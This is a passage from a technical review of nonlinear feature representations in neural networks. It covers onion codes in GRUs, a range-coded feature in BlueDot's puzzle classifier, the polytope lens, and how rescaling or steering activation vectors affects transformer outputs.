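The third hypothesis came from looking at the gates. In a network with 1,024 entries, different groups of gates closed sharply at different positions, freezing part of the state for each token. In a network with 64 entries, all the gates closed gradually and together. With that pattern, the network would write every token into the same part of the state, each at a smaller scale than the last.

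The group tested this with an edit that changes the token at position $j$ by plain addition:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^{j} + \beta j + b.$$

$E_{\text{new}}$ and $E_{\text{old}}$ are vectors for the new and old tokens, and the scale $s_j$ depends only on the position. The 30 token vectors and the four parameters of the scale were learned while the GRU stayed frozen. The main term of the scale is $g\gamma^j$, which shrinks by a constant factor with each position if $\gamma$ is below 1.

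At size 64, the edited state produced the intended sequence 87 per cent of the time. This fell to 21 per cent when the group fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, which removes the learned decay. If $\beta = 1$ is taken literally, the scale can still change by a fixed step at each position, so the control shows that the learned decay matters but does not itself remove all dependence on position.

The test for position subspaces was harder than the onion edit because it changed about half the tokens at once instead of one. But the test for token pairs also changed only one token, and it failed at size 64. A code with a subspace for each position would have passed that test too, since swapping pairs copies everything that swapping positions does.

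The edit's success does not by itself show that a network uses an onion representation, because the edit also works 94 per cent of the time at size 1,024, where each position has its own subspace. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this is because $s_j$ contains a separate scale for every entry of the state. If the entries decay at different rates, the edit can approximate gates that shut one group at a time. The case for onions at sizes 48 and 64 therefore depends on both the edit working where the searches for subspaces fail and the gates closing gradually.

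Separate scales also mean that a token's vector may change direction from one position to the next, whereas in a perfect onion it would not. A linear probe could in principle exploit those differences, but at size 64 it could not. A linear probe that had to name all the tokens at once was right 1 per cent of the time, and a small nonlinear network in its place was right 4 per cent of the time. The same probes scored 89 and 95 per cent on the networks of the same size trained with blank tokens.

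A probe that removes tokens one at a time did far better, recovering 97 per cent of sequences at size 64. It identifies the most prominent token, subtracts that token's vector at the scale for its position, and repeats this on what remains. A newly trained GRU decoder that received its own outputs scored 98 per cent, against 25 per cent for one that did not. The paper concludes that decoding an onion representation without such feedback is "impossible", but these results show only that several trained decoders failed. The size of the gap does suggest that reading later tokens depends on removing the earlier ones first.

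### A worked example

Suppose a hidden state has two entries, the letters are $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 1)$, and the scales for the three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence *a b a* becomes

$$1a + 0.1b + 0.01a = (1.01,\ 0.1).$$

Reading the sequence starts with the largest entry, which belongs to *a*. Subtracting $1a$ leaves $(0.01, 0.1)$. The largest entry now belongs to *b*, and subtracting $0.1b$ leaves $(0.01, 0)$. The last letter is therefore *a*, and subtracting $0.01a$ leaves $(0, 0)$.

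Each decimal digit in the two entries marks a position in the sequence. The entry 1.01 means that *a* is in first and third place, and 0.10 means that *b* is in second place. To change the second letter to *a*, we change the second digit of each entry by adding $0.1(a - b) = (0.1, -0.1)$. This gives $(1.11, 0)$, the state for *a a a*.

Without the factor of 0.1, the edit gives $(2.01, -0.9)$, which no three-letter sequence produces. The reader still outputs *a a a*, with $(0.9, -0.9)$ left over, but only because the third letter was already *a*. If the third letter had been a *c* with its own entry, the reader would have output *a* instead, because the 0.01 on *c* would have been smaller than the 0.9 left on *a*.

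The effect of strength is clearest if we start from *a a a*, stored as $(1.11, 0)$, and add $\alpha(b - a)$, as in additive steering.

| Strength $\alpha$ | New state | Sequence read | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (1.10, 0.01) | *a a b* | nothing |
| 0.1 | (1.01, 0.10) | *a b a* | nothing |
| 0.5 | (0.61, 0.50) | *a b b* | (−0.39, 0.39) |
| 1 | (0.11, 1.00) | *b a a* | nothing |

The vector $b - a$ always means "replace an *a* with a *b*", but its strength determines which *a* it replaces. Increasing the strength moves the *b* from last place to the middle and then to first place, with a faulty state in between, rather than giving more *b* in the ordinary sense.

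The same example shows why a linear probe cannot recover every letter. The two entries of a three-letter state always add up to 1.11, so all eight sequences of *a* and *b* lie on one straight line. In order of the second entry, they are *aaa*, *aab*, *aba*, *abb*, *baa*, *bab*, *bba*, *bbb*. A linear probe can split this line at only one point, which is enough to separate the sequences that start with *a* from those that start with *b*. But the second letter goes *a, a, b, b, a, a, b, b* along the line, so no single split can separate its two values.

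Csordás and colleagues built their own, slightly larger toy model. It stores each token at 0.4 times the scale of the one before. When output begins, the sign of the scale flips, so the model subtracts each token it has just produced from the state at the same scale at which it was stored. The factor has to be below 0.5 so that the scales of all later tokens add up to less than the scale of the current one. With a factor of 0.4, they add up to at most two thirds of it, so the current token still dominates even if every later one is the same rival token. All five versions they trained scored perfectly.

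### Whether the code is still linear

An onion breaks the strong linear representation hypothesis because scaling a vector changes which feature it represents, not just the feature's intensity. In the worked example, multiplying the vector for "*b* in second place" by ten gives the vector for "*b* in first place". A list of directions found in the state would include *a* and *b* but not their order. We also can't clear one position without affecting the others, because deleting the component along $b$ deletes every *b* in the sequence.

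There is a fair rejoinder. Once we know the scale, every edit is still vector addition. Write $x_{ij} = 1$ if position $j$ holds token $i$ and 0 otherwise. The state of a perfect onion is then

$$h = \sum_{i,j} x_{ij}\, s_j E_i,$$

which is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, exactly as in the standard statement of the hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues anticipated this move when they remarked that nonlinear codes can be seen as linear ones with "more exotic features".

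The hypothesis has also survived apparent counterevidence before, when researchers redescribed the features. A comment by the researcher Neel Nanda, published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, describes a transformer trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Nonlinear probes could recover whether a square held a black or a white piece, but linear probes could not, which looked like evidence against the hypothesis. Chris Olah suggested that the model might be using different features, and Nanda then found that it stored each piece linearly as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Similarly, in the GRUs of size 256, the search for positions mostly failed and the search for token pairs succeeded.

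The redescription helps less with the onion. It makes storage linear, but each token's features for different positions share one direction, so a projection onto that direction cannot separate them. In Garg and colleagues' terms, the state has linear storage without linear access. The redescription also works only if the features $x_{ij}$ are always 0 or 1, since any other value could turn one feature into another, so a feature's strength cannot represent intensity. The code can still be called linear in the sense that the state is a sum of features, but a probe or a fixed steering vector will fail on it.

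### Whether a transformer could do the same

Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could develop onion representations but say they did not test this. Their argument is about capacity. Giving each of 30 tokens a separate direction in each of nine positions takes 270 directions (the paper says 300), which is a lot for a vector with 64 entries. An onion needs only 30 directions, used at different scales. Large language models have far bigger vectors but also an enormous number of features, so they may be under similar pressure to compress.

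A control experiment in the same paper weakens the argument that lack of space leads GRUs to learn the onion code, which stores tokens by scale. GRUs whose decoder received blank tokens instead of its own outputs learned a largely linear code, though they had the same 64 entries and the same sequences to store. At that size, the deciding factor was whether the decoder received its own outputs, which make it easy to peel each token off the stored state in turn. With 48 entries, the GRUs that received blank tokens no longer solved the task well, while the autoregressive ones still did, so lack of space probably does favour the onion code at the smaller size.

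Transformers have much less need to pack a sequence into one vector, because attention can fetch information from each earlier token directly. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) gave small networks lists of pairs, such as *A 2 C 3 F 9*, followed by a letter whose partner they had to name. Transformers with vectors of 32 or more entries did this almost perfectly. The researchers then corrupted the relevant letter in the list and restored single activation vectors to their original values. Restoring the vector at the letter's partner almost completely recovered the answer, while restoring the one at the final query hardly helped. The transformers had stored each association at its own place in the text and looked it up when needed. An onion representation suits this task poorly, because its contents can be read only in a fixed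 order.

Normalisation is less of an obstacle to storing tokens by scale than to peeling them off. RMSNorm removes the overall length of a vector but keeps the ratio between a token stored at 1 and a token stored at 0.1. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* also found that small changes in length did little harm to prediction accuracy in Pythia-410M. Peeling is harder because a layer has to subtract the first token at its scale in the residual stream to expose the second, and normalisation removes that scale from the layer's input. In the worked example, an error of 5 per cent in subtracting the first *a* leaves 0.05, which is half the scale of the second letter and five times the scale of the third. A GRU avoids this problem because nothing rescales its state between steps and every entry stays between −1 and 1.

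Numerical precision also limits how many layers an onion can have. In the toy that shrinks by a factor of 0.4 each time, the ninth token has a scale of about 0.0007. Many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. Rounding erases any addition smaller than half that gap, so a single entry would lose the eighth and ninth tokens. Csordás and colleagues do not know how much an onion can hold, but they report that their GRUs learned onions easily even in this format, perhaps because many entries store the same information with different rounding errors.

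The more serious objection is interference between features whose directions are not quite perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, or 0.016. If 100 other features are active at strength 1 and their effects on a reading are independent, they shift it by about 0.16. This does little harm to an ordinary feature, which reads as 0.84 or 1.16 instead of 1. In an onion with scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the same shift is larger than the second layer and sixteen times the third. Nonlinear codes in general have this weakness, because the effect of a small disturbance depends on what else is present along the direction.

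The argument is informal, and a network could get around it. Training can make the most important directions much closer to perpendicular than random ones, or reserve a few dimensions for the onion. A network that only memorises can also fit its boundaries closely around the cases it has seen, but one that has to generalise meets new combinations of features. The GRUs avoided the problem because they had to store only the sequence. Onions in a large language model therefore seem most likely to have few layers and to sit in dimensions reserved for them, and seem unlikely to be a general method of storage.

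### Tests in other architectures

No published work appears to have tested whether a large language model or a state-space model uses the kind of onion found in the GRUs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists the onion in a GRU among the counterexamples to the strong hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* cites Csordás and colleagues as also covering "reduced-scale LLMs", but they experimented only on GRUs and their own toy model.

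The closest result in a transformer comes from *Order by Scale*, which studied a small model with attention layers but no MLPs. The model represents the order of two items by their relative magnitudes in a weighted sum. With made-up weights, *a* before *b* might be $0.7a + 0.3b$, and *b* before *a* would be $0.3a + 0.7b$. Attention produces such sums naturally because it averages vectors from earlier tokens using weights it computes. RMSNorm would not damage this code, since only the ratio of the weights matters. The paper contrasts this code with the onion, where absolute scale identifies the position, and leaves the search for similar codes in large language models to future work.

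A follow-up, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition*, trained sparse autoencoders on a toy model of this kind. In one autoencoder, a single feature's value correlated at 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first item than to the second. Rescaling that feature made the model swap the two items in 49.8 per cent of all outputs, and in 77.8 per cent of those where the feature was active. This is direct evidence that changing only the size of a feature can change the order of a transformer's output. But the toy model handled only two items, so their weights can be far enough apart to stay distinguishable despite a good deal of interference.

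Existing tools might also fail to detect an onion that is present. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes a sparse autoencoder that finds the direction that best matches the activation vector, subtracts the vector's component along it, and repeats this on the remainder. This finds some features that a single round of weighted sums cannot, and the paper applies it to the vision models CLIP and DINOv2. But each step removes the whole component along a direction, whereas decoding an onion requires removing only one layer of it. Given the state $(1.01, 0.1)$, the method would subtract $1.01a$ and then $0.1b$, and report one *a* and one *b*, missing the second *a*, which is recorded only in the last digit of 1.01.

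State-space models are a more natural place to look, since like GRUs they carry a fixed-size state from token to token. In Mamba, a gate $\Delta_t$ sets both how fast the old state decays and how strongly the new token enters. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) explains that a high value nearly resets the state and a low value preserves it, much like a GRU's gate. The difference that matters for onions is that a GRU computes its gate from the hidden state as well as the token, so the gate can close as the sequence goes on, while Mamba computes $\Delta_t$ from the current token's vector alone. The first layer of a Mamba model therefore has little information about its position in the sequence, and a gate that closes with position would have to come from a later layer, whose input already carries information about earlier tokens.

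So far, the code researchers have found in Mamba looks closer to linear. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) examined models trained on a task much like the one with letters and partners. Projecting their states, which had at first looked uninterpretable, onto the model's vocabulary approximately recovered the stored pairs. But that task requires access to any pair at any time, so a network would gain little from learning an onion. A repeat task like the one for the GRUs would be a better test.

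## Two independent features on one axis of a small classifier

BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a 2026 competition, provides a much simpler case than the onion. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small text classifier and told entrants that one hidden layer represents seven properties of a text linearly and an eighth "in a different way". Entrants had to find the eighth property and work out its geometry. The answer was a range code, in which the network stores whether a text mentions a country along much the same axis as whether it mentions food.

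### The model and its odd feature

The classifier gives short texts eight yes/no labels. Six record whether the text mentions a number, a colour, a food, a country, a person or a body part. The other two concern its sentiment and whether it is a question. Several labels can apply at once, as in "Is sushi popular in Peru?", which is a question about a food and a country. A small pretrained language model, MiniLM, first turns the text into a list of 384 numbers. A five-layer MLP then computes a separate probability for each label. Between layers it applies a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The layer in the puzzle has 64 neurons.

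In July 2026, one solver published an analysis that began with two probes for each property, a linear one and a small neural network, both trained on all 64 values. The solver scored them by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a probe scores a random text with the property higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

For seven properties, both probes scored at least 0.995. For "country", the linear probe scored 0.487 and the nonlinear probe 0.987. The layer therefore contains the information, which later layers need to label countries correctly, but a weighted sum cannot extract it.

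### Ruling out simpler explanations

The network might not have needed to store "country" separately. For example, if a text mentioned a country exactly when it mentioned a food or a person but not both, later layers could work out the country label from those two features. The solver compared the country label with three logical combinations (and, or, exactly one) of every pair of the other labels, 63 in total. The best one matched the country label on 51.2 per cent of texts. With about 1,500 texts, chance easily produces a figure like that.

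The solver next tested whether texts about countries form a single cluster. The solver separately averaged the vectors of texts with and without a country, then assigned each text to the nearer average. This was right 49.5 per cent of the time, so the solver concluded that the country texts have no common centre. The test can't show this, because the boundary between two averages is flat, which makes the classifier linear. It would also fail if the country texts formed a tight ball surrounded by a shell of other texts, because the two groups would have the same average.

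The length of the whole vector did better. Vectors for texts that mention a country tend to be shorter, and ranking texts by vector length, shortest first, gave an AUC of 0.79, well above chance but far below 0.987. Length therefore captures only part of the code.

### Finding the axis

The solver then trained a *quadratic probe*, whose score can depend on squares and products of its inputs as well as on a weighted sum:

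$$s(x) = x^{\top} A x + w^{\top} x + b.$$

Here $x$ holds the text's coordinates on the eight perpendicular directions along which the activation vectors vary most, and training sets the matrix $A$, the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. This probe scored 0.973. To see what it had learned, the solver rewrote the first term as a sum over perpendicular axes $q_i$:

$$x^{\top} A x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i \cdot x)^2.$$

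Each $\lambda_i$ weights the squared position on one axis. The largest in magnitude was −8.47 and the next was −2.58, so one axis dominated. Its weight is negative, so the score falls as a text moves away from the middle of that axis in either direction. Position on this axis alone gave an AUC of 0.944.

The axis had a cosine of 0.87 with the linear probe's "food" direction and less than 0.4 with each of the others, so the solver tried the food direction itself. Squaring a text's projection onto it predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976, slightly higher than the quadratic probe's AUC with all eight directions.

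The sign of the projection indicates whether the text mentions food, and its distance from zero indicates whether it mentions a country. People often mention countries when they write about food, but this is unlikely to explain the pattern because the two labels were nearly independent in the data. Their four combinations occurred 368, 386, 381 and 365 times.

### Four bands

The axis therefore has four bands. The positions below are made up and evenly spaced to keep the arithmetic simple, but their order follows from the analysis.

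| Position on the food axis | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text mentions | neither | a country | a country and a food | a food |
| Squared position | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

If the four kinds of text are equally common, the linear probe fails because texts with and without a country have the same average position, 0. A threshold at −2 would classify three of the four bands correctly, but the usual training method doesn't find it, because the best-fitting weight is zero when the two distributions are symmetric about the same average.

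The four positions also have a simple formula. Let $f$ be 1 if the text mentions a food and −1 if it does not. Let $e$ be 1 if the text mentions exactly one of the two subjects and −1 otherwise. Then the position is

$$t = 2f + e.$$

A text with a country and no food has $f = -1$ and $e = 1$, so $t = -1$, as in the table. This is an onion with two layers, where the sign of $t$ gives $f$ and subtracting $2f$ leaves $e$. Another solver's result fits this description. One projection separated country texts within each food group, and multiplying it by the sign of "food" raised the accuracy of a linear probe for "country" from 43 to 93 per cent.

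One could therefore still describe the representation as linear by choosing $f$ and $e$ as the features, as with the pieces in the Othello model. But the classifier has to output "country", which is not a weighted sum of $f$ and $e$, so a later layer still has to compute it nonlinearly.

### How the next layer reads it

Two neurons are enough to read "country" from the idealised axis. One computes $\max(0, t-2)$ and the other $\max(0, -t-2)$. Their sum is 0 in the two inner bands and 1 in the two outer ones, so the network can get the country output by subtracting this sum from a constant.

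The real network uses a similar arrangement in two dimensions. A third solver found a plane within the 64-dimensional space where texts that mention a country lie near the centre and the rest lie further out. The direction from the centre indicates food and sentiment. A probe restricted to one learned dimension classified 94.7 per cent of texts correctly for "country", compared with 97.3 per cent for a probe restricted to two, so the single axis is roughly a one-dimensional projection of this plane. In the next layer, the 16 neurons that matter most for "country" each respond on one side of a line across the plane. These sides face outwards in different directions, and together the neurons approximate the distance from the centre.

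This solver also changed the activation vectors to check that the network uses the plane. Moving the vectors of texts without a country towards the centre, while leaving everything else unchanged, flipped the country output 82.1 per cent of the time. Moving the vectors of texts with a country outwards flipped it 99.2 per cent of the time. The other seven outputs changed only about 1 per cent of the time. The evidence on how this feature is stored, how it is read and what changing it does all supports the same code, and such agreement is rare in work on language models.

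### What a push along the food direction would do

None of these solvers reported steering the classifier steadily along the food direction, so the following is a deduction from the geometry, using the made-up positions.

Suppose a text mentions neither subject and we push it from −3 towards 3. After it passes −2, the network labels it as mentioning a country but not food. After 0 it gets both labels, and after 2 it keeps only the food label. Plotted against the strength of the push, the country output would rise and then fall, like a peaked tuning curve. Someone who tested only a very strong push would conclude that the food direction has nothing to do with countries.

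The usual difference-of-means method gives a worse result. Texts that mention a food average 2 on the axis and texts that don't average −2, so the steering vector for "food" is a step of 4.

| Starting text | Position before | Position after | Labels after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | 1 | country and food |
| A country | −1 | 3 | food |

The vector adds "food" both times, but it also reverses the country label both times, because a step of 4 in the formula changes $f$ from −1 to 1 and leaves $e$ unchanged. If a text still mentions exactly one of the two subjects, and it now mentions a food, it can no longer mention a country. The same method gives no steering vector for "country", because the difference between the two averages is zero.

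The measurements in the plane support the first deduction. The third solver placed activation vectors at different points across the plane and found that the country output was on inside an ellipse around the centre and off outside it. A straight line that crosses the ellipse from outside enters once and leaves once, which gives the same off-on-off sequence. But some lines miss the ellipse, so a push along the food direction might never turn "country" on for some texts.

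The food output is harder to predict. Replacing every text's position in the plane with the average position reduced accuracy for "country" to 50.1 per cent but lowered it for each of the other properties by at most about two percentage points, so the network must also store "food" outside the plane. A push confined to the plane could change the country label without changing the food label, whereas a difference-of-means vector over all 64 neurons would shift every copy of "food" together.

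### Whether the network was built this way

BlueDot introduced the puzzle by saying that most networks represent features linearly but "Ours doesn't", so it clearly chose the model for its nonlinear representation. It does not appear to have published how it trained the model.

The network's internals suggest the code was deliberate. Just before the layer's ReLU, a linear probe can still detect "country" well. Almost all of that signal is in 53 neurons whose values are negative for nearly every text, and a linear probe on those neurons alone is 98.1 per cent accurate. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which erases the linear copy of "country" and leaves only the copy that depends on distance. The solver who found this suspected the training had penalised the network whenever a linear probe could detect "country" at this layer.

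A comparison model supports this conclusion. Another entrant trained a network of the same design on the same eight labels, with a constraint on three of the 64 neurons but initially no penalty on linear codes. A linear probe read "country" from the equivalent layer with an AUC of at least 0.9996. Eight features fit easily into 64 dimensions, so lack of space, the explanation the July analysis proposed, does not account for the puzzle model's code.

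The case therefore shows that a network can store, read and use two independent features on one axis, but it gives no reason to expect ordinary training to produce such codes. The evidence also comes from one small classifier, known mainly through forum posts by people competing to explain it.

### Comparing linear and nonlinear probes

The solvers' first step, which works on any model, is to train a linear and a nonlinear probe for the same property on the full activation vector and compare their scores on new texts. The probes need the full vector because a property that cannot be read along one direction may be stored linearly along another. If the nonlinear probe scores much higher, the information is present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

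A range code, a ball inside a shell and a logical combination of two linear features can all produce the gap, so the gap does not identify the form. In the last case, the network may never compute the property. If it stores "food" and "person" linearly, a nonlinear probe can learn to detect texts that mention exactly one of them, even if no later layer uses that fact. The check against combinations of labels partly guards against this, but evidence that the network uses the property requires changing the activation vector and observing the output.

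The absence of a gap is even less informative. Before the ReLU, the puzzle network held both a linear copy of "country" and a copy based on distance from the centre. That distance alone classified 93.1 per cent of texts correctly. A linear probe would have done well there too, so a researcher comparing probes would have had no reason to look for the second copy. The result also depends on the layer. In one solver's tests, a linear probe for "country" was 99 per cent accurate one layer before the puzzle layer, 43 per cent accurate at that layer and 96 per cent accurate one layer after it.

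Both probes can also fail, as they did on the GRUs with 64 entries, because the nonlinear probe must be able to do the decoding that the code requires. Learning to decode and remove nine tokens in order is harder for a small network than learning to square a projection.

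## Rescaling a whole activation vector

Multiplying a whole activation vector by a positive number changes its length but not its direction. Under the linear representation hypothesis, this scales every feature's strength by the same factor without changing any feature's meaning. In the puzzle classifier, however, tripling a vector on the idealised axis moves a text from −1 to −3, and the network no longer labels it as mentioning a country. Whether the same can happen in a transformer depends largely on normalisation.

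### The polytope lens

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) argues that directions alone cannot describe a network with nonlinear neurons. Each ReLU neuron switches on at a flat boundary in the space of possible inputs. The boundaries of many neurons divide this space into regions called *polytopes*, each with its own set of active neurons. Within one region, the network therefore applies a single *affine map*, which consists only of weighted sums and constants. Crossing a boundary switches one neuron on or off and changes the map slightly, so neighbouring regions usually transform their inputs similarly.

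Scaling an activation vector can move it across the boundary where a neuron switches on. Suppose a layer has two neurons, which compute $\max(0, x-2)$ and $\max(0, y)$. The input (1, 1) gives the output (0, 1). Multiplying the input by 4 changes the output to (2, 4). Its first component is no longer zero, so the next layer may detect a feature that was absent before. This happens because the first neuron's offset of 2 keeps its boundary away from the origin. Scaling by a positive factor never moves a vector across a boundary that passes through the origin.

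When Black and colleagues scaled up a hidden layer's activations in InceptionV1, an image classifier, the network classified a picture of a cougar as a cheetah. The new label was often a related category, which they counted as evidence that directions carry meaning. They concluded that a direction keeps its meaning only within some range of scales, and that the usual theory gives no way to tell where the range ends. They hoped polytopes would provide one, and tested three predictions.

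They predicted that small regions of activation space would have a single meaning even where a neuron or direction has several. When they grouped nearby activation vectors in InceptionV1 and in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, most groups had one clear meaning. Grouping GPT-2's vectors only by which neurons were active also produced meaningful groups, including one for decimal points and another for spans of time. But they also extracted 64 directions from a layer of GPT-2 small and checked which groups contained the vectors best aligned with each direction. Most of these directions kept one meaning across many regions, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts.

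The evidence for the polytope view is also weaker than it looks. Two vectors that are close together in thousands of dimensions have nearly everything in common, so they should have similar meanings under almost any theory. Neel Nanda suggested a more demanding test, which is to check whether positions along one direction fall into several meaningful groups. The puzzle classifier passes this test, but Black and colleagues reported no case that does.

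The second prediction was that boundaries would be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. This held in the trained InceptionV1 but not in an untrained copy. The difference was small, though it grew in later layers.

The third prediction, that a scaled vector would change class where it crossed many boundaries, was only partly correct. Scaling vectors down took them through a dense shell of boundaries roughly halfway to the origin. Scaling them up crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the predicted class still changed often. The class can change without crossing a boundary because, within one region, multiplying the input by $c$ multiplies the weighted sums but not the constants. For example, if two classes have scores of $2c + 3$ and $3c + 1$, the first has the higher score at $c = 1$ (5 to 4) and the second at $c = 3$ (10 to 9). Polytopes therefore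 give at most a lower limit on the range of scales over which a direction keeps its meaning.

### The objection from normalisation

Nanda's main objection was that a transformer normalises the residual stream every time a layer reads it. A feature stored as a direction survives this, but a feature that depends on the vector being in a particular region could be lost when normalisation moves the vector elsewhere. The amount of rescaling also depends on every other feature present, so it would be hard to control. Nanda therefore expected training to favour meaningful directions.

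*Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic* describes how LayerNorm sends all vectors that point the same way to a single point on a sphere. The neurons' boundaries still divide the sphere into regions, but rescaling the residual stream cannot move a vector from one region to another. InceptionV1 lacks this invariance to rescaling. The version that Black and colleagues used has batch normalisation, which in a trained network applies the same fixed constants to every vector, so it does not remove differences in length.

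The title is broader than the argument supports, as acknowledged in a discussion below the post. The argument covers only rescaling the whole vector, and adding a second direction can still move the point on the sphere into a new region. In an earlier example, steering changed the vector (3, 4) to (8, 4), which raised the normalised first entry from 0.85 to 1.26. This would switch on a neuron with a threshold of 1, whereas doubling the vector to (6, 8) would leave it off.

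Rescaling the residual stream does have a delayed effect, because each layer adds its output to the unnormalised stream. Write $f(h)$ for a layer's contribution. Since the layer reads only the normalised vector, $f(ch) = f(h)$ for any positive $c$, and the stream after the layer is

$$ch + f(ch) = c\left(h + \frac{f(h)}{c}\right).$$

The layer's output is the same as it would have been without the rescaling. The next normalisation removes the overall factor of $c$, but the layer's contribution still counts for only $1/c$ as much relative to what was already there.

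The same argument applies to every later layer and to the final output, which also comes from a normalised vector. Multiplying a token's vector by $c$ is therefore equivalent to leaving it unchanged and dividing all later contributions to that token by $c$, apart from the effect of the tiny constant in the normalisation formula. Suppose the vector is (4, 0) and the next layer adds (0, 1). The result, (4, 1), points 14 degrees away from the original direction. The same addition turns the vector by only 7 degrees if we double it first and by 27 degrees if we halve it, so later layers have less effect on a larger vector.

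Rescaling can still change the final output in complicated ways, because the second layer after it receives a different direction and so computes a different contribution. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* makes the general point that each later contribution depends nonlinearly on any earlier edit.

Models may themselves use the effect of vector length. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023) reports that in GPT2-XL the stream's norm grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer, or nearly fivefold between layers 5 and 41. Its preferred explanation is that a layer cannot easily delete old information, because it would have to subtract that information at the right scale, which normalisation has hidden. It is easier for the layer to write new information at a slightly larger scale, so that it outweighs the old. In some other models, though, the norm shrinks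 across some layers.

### Turning and rescaling in Pythia

To find out whether direction or length matters more, one can turn a vector without changing its length, rescale it without turning it, and compare the damage. The comparison is only fair if the two changes are equally large. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* therefore moves each vector by the same distance $\delta$ in both cases. Rescaling multiplies it by $1 \pm \delta/\|h\|$, and turning rotates it towards a random perpendicular direction by the angle

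$$\theta = \arccos\left(1 - \frac{\delta^2}{2\|h\|^2}\right).$$

Moving a vector of length 20 by a distance of 1 can change its length by 5 per cent or turn it by about 3 degrees. Moving it by a distance of 5 can change its length by 25 per cent or turn it by about 14 degrees.

The study measured the model's *loss* on 281 sentences. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The study also tested subject-verb agreement on 200 pairs of sentences, such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs". The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Pythia-410M normally has a loss of 4.107 and gets 89.5 per cent of the pairs right.

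| Distance | Rise in loss after turning | Rise in loss after rescaling | Drop in agreement accuracy after turning | Drop in agreement accuracy after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.009 | not reported | not reported |
| 5 | 3.757 | 0.700 | 1.6 points | 20.4 points |
| 10 | 7.061 | 3.262 | 12.4 points | 33.5 points |

Changing the activation vector's direction damaged general prediction far more than rescaling it did, but rescaling did more damage to grammatical agreement. The paper concludes that direction and length have partly separate roles, with direction guiding attention and length helping with fine grammatical judgements.

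The contrast may partly reflect how the two tests work. The agreement test depends only on which of two sentences is more probable, so damage that lowers both probabilities equally does not affect the score. At distance 5, turning the vector made the correct next token about 40 times less probable on geometric average, but agreement accuracy hardly changed. The agreement result shows that rescaling disrupts the comparison between the two verb forms, but it does not show that the model stores grammatical number in the vector's length.

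The study also looked for information in vector length that might explain the effect. Words deeper in a sentence's grammatical tree tended to have longer vectors, with a correlation of 0.142, and rescaling reduced the correlation to 0.036. The original correlation accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in length. Random changes in length would also weaken any correlation with length, whether or not the model uses length, so this is weak evidence for the proposed mechanism.

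The comparison is further complicated because the researchers changed the vectors at every token position in each of layers 8 to 15, so the two kinds of change were equal in size only at the start. With $\delta = 5$, turned vectors had moved 35.9 from their normal values by layer 15, and rescaled vectors 12.7. Eight independent random steps of length 5 would typically add up to about 14. The network therefore amplified the turns, which explains part of the difference in loss. This amplification is informative about how layers respond to errors in direction, but it also means that the changes in the later layers had very different sizes.

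The researchers also chose at random whether to scale up or down and averaged the results. By the $1/c$ argument, scaling up weakens later layers and scaling down strengthens them, so the average combines two opposite interventions. They used only five random seeds, but the main differences were much larger than the variation between seeds.

Another experiment fits the $1/c$ argument well. The researchers ran the damaged model but gave layers 8 to 15 the normalised inputs from an undamaged run. This recovered 29.9 per cent of the loss caused by rescaling and 13.7 per cent of the loss caused by turning. With clean inputs, those layers compute their usual contributions, so the remaining damage from rescaling must come from adding these contributions to a stream of the wrong length and from how layers 16 to 23 process the result.

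The effect on loss was stronger in the larger Pythia-1.4B and also appeared in OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm. It reversed in TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm. There, rescaling did about five times as much damage as turning at a distance of 2. The paper suggests that the type of normalisation is responsible, which is hard to accept as it stands because both types remove a vector's length from a layer's input. A distance of 2 is about a tenth of a typical vector's length in Pythia-410M, but it could be a much larger fraction in TinyLlama, which would make the two tests incomparable.

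Results from other RMSNorm models also count against a general reversal. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) tested 18 models from families including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Guda split each activation vector into a small part closely tied to the next token and a large remainder, then either shrank the remainder or scrambled its direction. Scrambling disrupted the output far more. This test differs from the Pythia test because shrinking only one part of a vector also changes the direction of the whole vector.

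### What length does during steering

The study by Aparin and Gaintseva provides better evidence on RMSNorm models because it changes length and direction separately. It covers seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four datasets (one for truthfulness, one for toxicity and two for sentiment). Probes given only the vector's length were 45 to 58 per cent accurate, close to chance. On one sentiment dataset, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 92.5 per cent with the full vector, 92.4 per cent with the vector scaled to length one, and 53.4 per cent with the length alone.

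The same was true of Gemma, where length varies much more and so could carry more information. At the steering layer, the standard deviation of the length at the last prompt token was about 53 per cent of its mean in Gemma, against 6 to 9 per cent in the other models. These results do not rule out a code in which medium lengths mean one thing and both extremes another, as with "country" in the puzzle classifier, because a linear probe would miss it.

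For the steering experiments, Aparin and Gaintseva wrote the steered vector as

$$y = \beta r\left(\gamma s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\; v\right).$$

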